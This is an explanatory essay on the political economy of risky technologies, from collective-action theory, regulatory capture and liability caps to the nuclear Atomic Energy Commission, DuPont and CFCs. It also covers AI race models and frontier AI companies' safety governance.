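# Interest groups and coalitions in the development of risky technologies

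## Who gains, who pays and who organises

A risky technology is one whose failure or misuse can severely harm people who neither make it nor choose to use it. Examples include nuclear reactors, steam boilers, chemical weapons, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and some artificial intelligence systems. A reactor accident, for instance, can force people out of towns that never bought electricity from the plant. How safely firms build these technologies depends partly on engineering and partly on politics. Laws, permits and treaties change how much it costs to be careful or careless, so people with money or lives at stake try to change them. Economists and political scientists have studied for about sixty years which of these people tend to succeed.

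Economists usually start with the externality, a harm or benefit to people outside the transaction that causes it. If a factory sells solvent to a garage and the factory's waste seeps into a neighbour's well, the neighbour is harmed by a sale she had no part in. Neither buyer nor seller has a commercial reason to consider her loss, so the factory will probably take less care than it would if it owned the well.

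An interest group consists of people or organisations that share a stake in a decision and act to influence it. Solvent makers who hire a lobbyist to fight a waste rule are an interest group, and neighbours who share a polluted well become one when they do more than complain. A coalition is two or more groups that work for the same decision, whether or not they share a reason. For example, the neighbours could form a coalition with a filter company if they want a waste rule to protect their water and the company wants it to increase sales.

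### Why small groups organise first

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that people who would all gain from a decision will not necessarily work for it, even if every one of them is rational and self-interested. Cleaner air or a higher tariff reaches every member of the group, including those who did nothing to win it. So each member bears the full burden of her own effort but gets only a small share of the benefit, and in a large group her effort hardly changes the odds of success. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which all members would gain if they acted together but each does better by leaving the effort to others.

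The problem gets worse as a group grows. Each contributor receives a smaller share of the benefit, and it becomes less likely that a few members will gain enough to cover the cost for everybody. Organising also costs more, because someone has to find the members, negotiate who pays and staff an office before the group has won anything.

Olson distinguished three types of group. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains so much that it would pay the full cost alone. An "intermediate" group has no such member, but it is small enough for everyone to notice when someone doesn't contribute, so it may or may not act. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices whether a given member helps. It doesn't act unless members get a "selective incentive", a reward or penalty that depends on whether they contribute. Olson's example of a latent group that organised this way is the American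 Medical Association. Doctors joined partly for its journals and its help against malpractice suits, and its lobbying power was a by-product.

Olson's evidence is mostly descriptive, but it is consistent with his argument. Of 1,247 organisations in a congressional index of lobbies for the late 1940s, 825 represented business. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than twenty members. Business as a whole, however, is a large, latent group like any other. Olson observed that single industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, while the national business federations failed to stop progressive taxation and welfare laws. He did not conclude that business always wins, though people often cite him as if he had.

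### A rule worth having that may still fail

Suppose a safety rule would prevent $1 billion of harm a year, spread evenly over 300 million people, or about $3.33 each. Five manufacturers would have to spend a total of $400 million a year to comply, or $80 million each. The net benefit to the country would be $600 million a year.

If a good lobbying campaign can shift the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, a cut of that size is worth $16 million to each manufacturer and $80 million to the five together. If the campaign costs $10 million, any one of them would pay for it alone, which makes the five a privileged group. If it costs $50 million, no single firm would pay for it alone, but the five can meet in one room, agree to pay $10 million each and see at once who has not paid.

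A campaign of equal strength in favour of the rule is worth 67 cents to each citizen, or $200 million across the country. That is two and a half times what the manufacturers could justify spending, but hardly anyone will send the money. A citizen who gives a dollar cannot detect any change in the odds, and if the rule passes, she gets her $3.33 whether or not she gave. Even reading up on the proposal would take time worth more than that to her. The legislature therefore hears from five companies, sees that the question will decide few people's votes, and may well not pass the rule.

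A sixth firm makes the shut-off device that the rule would require, and it would earn $150 million a year from the sales, nearly twice what any single opponent stands to lose. Raising the rule's chance of passing by twenty percentage points is worth $30 million to this firm, and it can spend without anyone else's agreement. Olson called a large company in this position a "group of one", which can simply hire the lobbyists it needs.

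The five opponents still have more money at stake, $400 million against $150 million, and they may still win. But the legislature now hears technical testimony on both sides, and the public, though inactive, has an ally with money to spend.

Whether this ally is good for the public depends on where its $150 million comes from. If it is profit on devices that the five manufacturers buy, their $400 million cost already includes it. That part of the cost is a transfer to another firm, so the country's net gain rises from $600 million to $750 million. If the sixth firm instead earns the money by charging the public more once the rule has shut out its competitors, the net gain stays at $600 million and each citizen's share falls from $3.33 to $2.83.

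### Firms that go looking for regulation

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation and benefit most from it. The state can tax and forbid, which companies cannot, so an industry may ask it for cash, barriers against new competitors, measures that weaken substitute products or promote complementary ones, or enforced prices. Cash is often the least attractive of these because every newcomer to the industry will claim a share. Stigler's example was American oil quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry just as well.

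Elections do not readily correct this. Voters choose rarely and on every issue at once, so few find it worth learning about any one measure. Representatives who refuse favours to ten large industries face ten groups determined to replace them, and they cannot hold their seats with the votes of people whom those favours would have only mildly annoyed.

Stigler's best test used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railways ran mostly long hauls on which trucks competed poorly, and where the roads were good. These three conditions accounted for about half of the variation among 48 states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Good roads are a public-interest reason to allow heavy trucks, so his figures combine public and private motives. A second test,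 on occupational licensing, gave weaker results. He admitted that they were "not robust" and that more than half of the coefficients were not statistically significant.

Readers came to treat Stigler's article as the founding text of "regulatory capture", the steering of a rule or regulator toward the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. The article never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Critics now accuse AI companies that ask for regulation of regulatory capture.

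Even sympathetic readers think Stigler claimed too much, and a retrospective in ProMarket, the Stigler Center's publication at the University of Chicago, lists this first among five core weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman offered a milder version that fits safety rules better. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his example of drug approval in the United States. Requiring proof that a drug is safe and effective may well be good for patients, but it also costs a small innovator far more, relative to its means, than an established company. A rule can do both, so showing that it helps established companies does not settle whether it also helps the public.

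### Four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that capture described regulation in general. In the late 1970s he sent students into government agencies to check the theory against what officials did, according to *The Politics of Regulation*, Contemporary Thinkers' short account of the resulting book. His own scheme starts with whether a proposal's costs fall on a few people or many, and whether its benefits do. The examples in the table come from a teaching slide by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2001).

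| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics (river and harbour works) | Majoritarian politics (increases in welfare) |

The hypothetical safety rule is a case of entrepreneurial politics because five manufacturers oppose it and nobody is organised in favour. It passes only if a legislator or campaigner works to turn the public's weak interest in it into votes. Once the sixth firm supports the rule, it becomes a case of interest-group politics, because both sides are then organised and funded.

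If the manufacturers can instead pass the whole $400 million on to their customers, at $1.33 per person, they have little reason to fight the rule. Without the sixth firm, the question becomes majoritarian, and most people would be $2 better off with the rule. With the sixth firm, it becomes client politics, where one company wants the rule badly and no organised group opposes it. The rule prevents the same harm in all four cases, which differ in whether firms can raise their prices and whether somebody sells the remedy.

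The entrepreneur in Wilson's scheme fills a gap that critics had found in Olson's theory. The economist Richard Wagner argued that politicians seeking votes may champion people who have no lobby, such as consumers or farm labourers. Olson accepted this point in a 1971 appendix, but added that even a casual look at special-interest legislation shows how much organisation still matters.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

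Legislators can seldom justify a rule in public by saying that it will make one company rich. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 paper by the economist Bruce Yandle, described how financial interests combine with public arguments for a rule. Yandle had joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. To his surprise, people from the regulated industries sometimes worried that he would get a costly rule removed.

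The name "bootleggers and Baptists" comes from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked them because they closed legal competitors one day a week. A politician who supports such a law gets a respectable reason from the Baptists and resources from the bootleggers, and the two groups do not have to meet.

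The bootlegger usually cares about the details of a regulation. Yandle explains in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that a bootlegger would not back a ban on Sunday drinking, because he wants less competition but the same demand for alcohol. Yandle's best example is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, expensive devices that clean sulphur out of smoke, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states welcomed the requirement, as did most environmental groups. Western mines lost the advantage of their cleaner coal, and electricity customers paid for equipment that some plants did not need.

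The sixth firm would behave in the same way if a different rule set only a safety target. If the five manufacturers could meet that target for $200 million by other means, the country would be $800 million ahead instead of $600 million, but the sixth firm would lobby against this rule.

In *Bootleggers & Baptists*, Susan Dudley (2018) describes a case of this from the 1980s, when she worked on waste regulation in the federal government. The Hazardous Waste Treatment Council, which represented waste-treatment companies, pressed the Environmental Protection Agency for rules that prescribed treatment technology and opposed rules based on the measured risk of each site. It also joined an environmental group in suing the agency for not listing used oil as hazardous. The agency had feared that listing would discourage recycling, but the court sent the decision back to the agency. Dudley places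 the case in a classification that Yandle and his grandson Adam Smith published in 2014, in which the two sides may work separately toward the same end, the bootlegger may support the Baptists or borrow their arguments, or the government may coordinate both.

The examples call for some caution. Yandle and Dudley both held senior posts in administrations that wanted less regulation, and Dudley's portrait of the council relies on a hostile magazine article. In their examples the rule was a poor one, but the theory doesn't require that. A company's profit explains why somebody organised for the rule, but one still has to add up the costs and benefits to learn whether it was worth having.

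### Paying the losers

In *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, Kenneth Oye and James Maxwell (1994) drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same mechanics. They studied a set of environmental cases, including the ozone treaty, and argued that regulation works best when the regulated firms gain something tangible from it. They called this a Stiglerian situation. The firms lobby for the rule and keep defending it, while its costs are spread too thinly to provoke strong opposition, so it tends to last. In an Olsonian situation, the benefits are spread over many people and the costs fall on a few. Such a rule is unstable even after it passes, because the losers keep working to weaken it and the winners have lost interest.

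The sixth firm does not by itself make the invented case an example of Stigler's theory, because the rule regulates the other five. If one of those five held the patent on the shut-off device instead, it would still pay $80 million to comply but would earn $150 million from its rivals and customers, a net gain of $70 million. The industry would no longer be united against the rule, and the four remaining opponents would have $320 million at stake instead of $400 million.

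Where no such gain exists, Oye and Maxwell would create one through compensation. The public could pay the manufacturers their full $400 million, at $1.33 a head, and each citizen would still be $2 better off. In an earlier conference version, *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests*, Oye and Maxwell (1993) write of "buying off" powerful potential losers. They also acknowledge that the Stiglerian route may protect a common resource at the expense of consumers and of firms that want to enter the market.

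Compensation has problems too. Stigler's point about cash applies here, because new firms will enter the industry to be paid for stopping unless the law fixes who may claim. Only the manufacturers know what compliance costs them, and they have an incentive to say it costs more than $80 million. Many people also think that those who endanger others should pay to remove the danger, so they would consider compensation wrong even if it made everyone richer. Compensation remains attractive mainly where the losers could block the rule and there are few enough of them to compensate.

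### Where the theory fits badly

All of these accounts assume that people know what they stand to gain and act on it. Olson thought his own theory was insufficient to explain charitable and religious lobbies, and he referred readers to psychology for mass movements. Counting a clear conscience as a benefit to people who march would let the theory cover these cases, but Olson saw that no behaviour could then count against it, and he did not think this helped much.

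The example's average loss of $3.33 a year per person may really consist of ruinous losses to a few people. If the $1 billion falls each year on a thousand families, each loses $1 million, enough to give them a reason to organise. But nobody knows which families will be harmed until the accident happens, so a diffuse interest becomes concentrated only afterwards, even though the total loss is the same.

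Yandle also takes the Baptists' moral beliefs as given, and does not explain why some dangers outrage people and others do not. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* adds that his 1983 article leaves out voters, although politicians often respond to their anger.

Yandle acknowledged that ideas and individuals make a difference, and the history of airline regulation supports this. Stigler reported in 1971 that the federal aviation board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since 1938, and the industry's protection looked very secure. By 1983, Yandle listed airline deregulation among the successful reforms. He credited fuel prices, new aircraft, population shifts and published research on what the old rules cost, and he singled out Alfred Kahn, the economist who had run the board. He also noted that some airline executives wanted the old protection back.

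John Samples (2010), reviewing a large study of lobbying by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, reports that business groups had more money and more lobbyists than citizens' groups, but that these resources bore little relation to who won. One reason may be that companies often oppose each other. The finding is evidence against the simple view that the side with more money wins. It is weaker evidence against Olson, because his most important cases are groups that never organise and so don't appear in a count of lobbying battles.

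Finally, a firm may not know whether a rule will help or hurt it. Suppose one of the five manufacturers thinks the rule is equally likely to cost it $80 million or to drive out a rival and bring in $60 million. Its expected loss is $10 million, but one new engineering report could turn that into an expected gain. Yandle observed that firms seek rules suited to the prices and technology they predict, and that they predict badly. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, ended up barred from new lines of business that offered more growth than the one its regulation protected.

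In 1998 the oil company Shell left the Global Climate Coalition, a business alliance that opposed the Kyoto protocol on greenhouse gases. Friends of the Earth credited its own campaigning, while Yandle pointed to Shell's plans to sell natural gas in countries that burned coal. The public record he cites is consistent with either explanation, which shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge motives in such cases.

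## What pushes a dangerous technology forward

The five manufacturers who fought the hypothetical safety rule took too little care because other people bore most of the harm. Companies also hurry when they expect the first one to market to take most of the profit. The law can make matters worse by limiting their losses to less than the harm they could cause. Governments often help companies, and have sometimes asked one agency both to promote a technology and to police it.

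### Racing for a market

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this kind of rivalry. The paper is about AI, but the model fits any technology that gives a large advantage to whoever succeeds first.

Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's technology works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. The paper's term for *e* is "enmity", but it need not involve any hostility. For a company, *e* is close to 1 if coming second is worth almost nothing.

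For example, two teams with μ and *e* both equal to 1 might start at a safety level of 0.8, with neither knowing its own capability or the other's. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. The cut also adds one percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which reduces the gain by 0.005. The team therefore makes the cut, and so does its rival. They keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and loss from another cut are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50%, although both teams would have been better off staying at 0.8.

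With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so it has little to lose by being reckless. The same cut in safety loses it 0.002, while the gain is unchanged. The teams keep cutting until safety reaches 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

Now suppose there are two teams and both know that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. If the weaker team drops all precautions, it scores 0.5. The stronger team can match that score with a safety level of 0.3, but if it is any more careful it will lose. The chance of disaster is therefore 70%. When second place is worth nothing, the leader can be only as careful as its lead is long. The formulas in the paper give these average chances of disaster when μ is 1:

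| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk is lowest in every row when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', which surprised the authors. But once teams know their own capabilities, it can be safer for them to know their rivals' too, if losing wouldn't be a catastrophe for them. More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters far more than shortcuts and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take dangerous shortcuts and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

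The percentages mean little because nobody can measure enmity or μ for a real industry. The teams also choose their safety level only once, and they can't watch each other, slow down together or sign an agreement. The model leaves out the people outside the race, who would suffer most from a disaster.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) relaxes the first of these assumptions. In its model, two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold each other back without government intervention. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can sustain itself, and which one occurs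 depends largely on what each firm expects of the other.

The model also gives the opposite result on information. If firms can hide their progress for a while, restraint is harder to keep up, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. For companies that compete over years and can respond to each other, this seems more realistic than a single blind choice. But firms in this model hold back only because they fear for their own profits, so a disaster that ruined a town but left both firms in business would give neither a reason to slow down.

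Evidence on how people behave in such races is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose in each round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate payoff, but they raised the player's own chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers expected more caution where the maximum was higher, but found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either.

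Players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also seemed to take more risks, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of two full versions of the analysis. The researchers noticed these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The setbacks also hit only the player who took the risk, which makes the game less dangerous than a race with a risky technology.

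### What the AI companies are racing for

The sums at stake in AI are now very large. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan to spend $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion of 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Much of this money goes to data centres and chips, which companies have to buy well before they know what customers will pay.

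Revenue is harder to establish, because the leading developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, are private companies. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) that the figure was close to $70 billion by late September. Press reports had put it at just over $40 billion only weeks earlier, so the new figure should be treated with some caution. Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source cited in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Such figures generally multiply a recent month's sales by twelve, so neither company has necessarily earned that much in any twelve-month period.

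Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how much of the hurry comes from the contest for the market. His model follows three companies from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, set to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. Removing the contest closes over nine-tenths of that gap in risk if it is done first, but less if each company is first made to count all the harm it adds. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

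Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that companies would put half of their computing power into research. The model therefore can't show how hard companies really race, but it does show that if they race this hard, impatience and disregard for shared danger explain only part of it, and the prize must explain the rest. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, the contest's average share falls to 44%.

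In the same model, a company that slows down alone achieves far less than a rule that binds everyone, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Anthropic faced this problem with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules that had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy now relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

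If rivals would have carried on, Anthropic might have lost its position by pausing and made the public only slightly safer. But a pledge with this exception lapses when the race is close, which is also when the fully informed leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model takes the fewest precautions. The exception also gives rivals less reason to expect restraint in return for their own. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow its development of AI capabilities, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several rival companies supported him. Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

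### Firms that cannot pay for the harm

If a company had to compensate everyone it harmed, it would have a reason to count their losses as its own, as long as it had the money to pay them. Lawyers call a person or firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, and so is not deterred by the full amount.

Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and cuts the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point. It is well worth having, because it saves society $500 million on average. But a firm with $5 billion in assets can't lose more than $5 billion, so the precaution is worth only $50 million to the firm, which does better to skip it and risk bankruptcy. The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $10 billion in assets.

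*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) set out the general theory. In one of its examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, even if the plant was not worth the danger, and might then spend too little on running it safely. Such a firm also has little reason to buy full insurance. In the $50 billion example, nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses that the firm would otherwise leave to the victims.

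Shavell also showed that the choice of legal standard can reduce the problem. Under strict liability, a firm owes compensation for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it owes compensation only if it took less than proper care. Suppose the $100 million precaution lowers the chance of the accident from 3% to 2%. Under strict liability, the firm expects to lose $150 million without the precaution and $200 million with it, including the $100 million it spends on the precaution, so it doesn't take the precaution. Under the negligence rule, the precaution frees the firm from liability, so it pays $100 million to avoid an expected loss of $150 million, even though it owns only a tenth of what the victims could lose.

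The negligence rule also has drawbacks. If a firm takes proper care and still causes an accident, the victims get nothing from the firm. Courts also have to know what proper care is, and with a new technology they often don't.

Whether AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the developer and the size of the harm. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to hope that investors put in more money.

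Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that the race for market share and other distortions mattered more than the danger that developers can't pay. He works for an insurance company that specialises in AI, so one might expect him to stress that danger. His figures date from mid-2025, when OpenAI was worth $300 billion. By September 2026 it was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg, so $20 billion now looks like a much smaller threat to the company.

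A high valuation, though, reflects what investors expect a company to earn, not the cash it has. A disaster large enough to produce a $20 billion claim would probably lower those expectations. The $20 billion is also a limit on insurance, not on the harm an AI system could cause. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) observes that even governments are judgment-proof when the risk is to human existence.

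### The Price-Anderson Act

Large companies worry that an accident with a dangerous technology could ruin their other businesses. In the mid-1950s, General Electric and Westinghouse could build power reactors, but they might have lost everything else they owned in a single accident. American insurers had pooled resources to cover $60 million per reactor. In 1957, scientists at the government's Brookhaven laboratory estimated that the worst accident they considered could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage.

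Reactor manufacturers told Congress that they would not risk their companies on a major accident, and utilities did not want to order reactors without protection either. Congress wanted a nuclear industry, partly because it feared falling behind other countries, and passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. Insurers would pay the first $60 million of public claims and the federal government the next $500 million. The industry would owe nothing beyond that total of $560 million, which was 8% of Brookhaven National Laboratory's highest estimate of property damage.

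Unlimited liability had deterred these firms because they had a lot to lose, and the Act removed that deterrent. A liability cap lets a rich firm ignore any harm above the cap, just as a poor firm can already ignore any harm beyond its assets.

From 1975 Congress shifted the government's share of accident coverage onto the reactor owners. Today each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme split the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). A 5% surcharge on those payments can bring the total, including the private insurance, to about $16.3 billion.

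After a $10 billion accident, for example, the site's insurers would pay $500 million and the owners would contribute $100 million per reactor. The owners would owe at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so full payment would take more than four years. A $50 billion accident would leave almost $34 billion uncovered. Congress would then have to decide whether to pay, and the Act does not specify a source for the money. The old arrangement still applies to reactors under 100 megawatts, including some of the new small designs. For these, the federal government covers the gap between a small insurance policy and a limit of $560 million.

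Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because the industry escapes part of the cost of the worst accidents. For a rough estimate of its value, suppose an accident at a single reactor caused $100 billion in damage and the scheme left about $84 billion of that unpaid. If the chance of such an accident is one in 100,000 a year, the cap saves the owner about $840,000 a year on average. If the chance is one in 10,000, it saves $8.4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the average annual premium for the first $500 million of coverage at a single-reactor site as $1.1 million. The subsidy could be modest or very large, because nobody knows the probability of such an accident well.

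Supporters reply that the scheme gives victims a secure source of money, which an ordinary lawsuit might not. Shavell's theory lends this argument some support, because a utility with $5 billion in assets could never have paid $16 billion by itself. The shared layer may therefore give victims more than they would have received with no cap and no pool. After a severe release, owners must also waive most of their legal defences. But the industry still regards the cap as a condition for building any new reactor, which suggests that the cap has considerable value. Congress extended the scheme in 2024 to the end of 2065.

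Past accidents don't settle the dispute. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and no American accident has yet exceeded the first layer of insurance. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost the public more than $90 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, liability for a similar accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion.

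Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, calls nuclear liability law a successful precedent and proposes a version for AI, in which developers would have limited but strict liability and would have to insure against it. "Successful" overstates the scheme's record, since its larger layer has never had to pay. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, also see that law as a model for AI, but they note that capping what a company owes does not limit the harm itself. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks why taxpayers should back a private technology that doesn't clearly provide a public good.

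### A promoter that was also the regulator

The Atomic Energy Commission licensed the first American commercial reactors and also wanted them built. It had run the country's nuclear programme since 1947, under the civilian control that scientists had campaigned for after the war. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors, and made the same five commissioners responsible for both encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from it.

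The conflict showed most clearly in safety research. The Commission's regulatory staff depended on the reactor development division for experiments. Milton Shaw, who ran that division from the mid-1960s, considered ordinary water-cooled reactors largely proven and gave priority to the breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it consumes. Meanwhile, manufacturers were selling water-cooled reactors several times larger than any in operation, and the regulators had too little evidence on what would happen if one lost its cooling water.

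If a main pipe broke, emergency systems would have to flood the core before it melted. In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested this on a small mock-up, and most of the emergency water never reached the core. The mock-up was too crude to prove that a real reactor would fail, but the calculations behind the licences had not predicted this result. The Commission responded with interim rules and kept issuing licences. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of its own laboratory researchers testified that they doubted those rules.

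The Commission also withheld unfavorable safety findings. In the mid-1960s, Brookhaven scientists updated their 1957 accident study for the larger reactors and arrived at much worse figures, which became public only in 1973. Publishing them earlier would have helped the public judge the risk but hurt the industry that the Commission was supposed to build up.

In 1973 the Commission's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division, and he resigned. By then critics no longer trusted any single agency to both develop and regulate nuclear power. President Nixon wanted one agency to develop all sources of energy, which became urgent after the oil embargo that autumn, and the nuclear industry hoped that a separate regulator would issue licences faster. Splitting the Commission therefore suited all of them, for different reasons. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave regulation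 to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had its own research office. Development went to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

The separation removed the formal conflict, but the old agency's habits persisted. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that the new regulator had still sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

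A similar conflict exists inside OpenAI. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to make advanced AI benefit humanity, and it later created a business to raise money for that mission. The nonprofit's board therefore had to oversee the safety of products that the business needed to sell. When OpenAI wanted to turn the business into a more conventional company, the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could object on behalf of the nonprofit. They let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025 on several conditions.

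The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, can still appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. The foundation's safety committee can order the company to hold back a model, even one that meets the company's own standards for release. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a director of the company. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

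This is formally a stronger separation than the Atomic Energy Commission had before 1973, because the people who can stop a release answer to a different board from the people who sell the product. But the two boards can have nearly the same members. The conditions require only two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board, and they allowed a year to arrange it. The foundation also received about 26% of the company's shares, which would be worth around $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation OpenAI reached in March 2026. The foundation therefore loses money if its committee delays a profitable model.

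## Producers that profit from safety rules

Some safety rules make money for the companies they regulate. A rule may create a market for a safer substitute by banning the cheaper original. It may also hurt competitors. If a new inspection scheme costs every firm $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year, but 20% for one that sells $50 million, which may have to close.

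Companies that sell across a country often prefer one national rule to many local ones. Suppose 20 states each write a rule that costs a company $3 million a year. A national rule that costs $40 million a year would save the company $20 million a year, even if it is stricter than any of the state rules. But the company saves money only if the national law overrides state and local laws on the same matter, which is called pre-emption. Otherwise, the company has to obey all 21 rules.

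Public trust can be worth money too. Customers usually can't judge whether a chemical plant or a medicine is safe, so an accident at one careless firm may scare them away from the whole industry. More careful firms therefore have a reason to want a rule that binds the careless one.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that General Motors' laboratories developed in the 1920s. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, make insulating foam and clean electronic parts. The American company DuPont sold them as Freon. By the mid-1970s, DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

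In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Because chlorine is a catalyst, a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner layer would endanger people's health.

DuPont replied that the theory was unproven. It helped pay for academic research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. It promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

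In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a DuPont customer and large maker of household products, announced that it would take CFCs out of its aerosols. Other companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and in 1978 the federal government banned most of the rest. European governments refused to do the same, so producers such as Britain's ICI and France's Atochem kept selling CFCs for spray cans. American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

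They now had more factories than they needed. For over a decade prices rose no faster than inflation, and DuPont had to give its large customers heavy discounts. It cut its costs, but the business remained barely profitable.

DuPont had also looked for substitutes, spending some $70 million on the search in the second half of the 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005). Its scientists found several, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to regulate uses of CFCs other than aerosols, and DuPont helped set up a lobby of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal.

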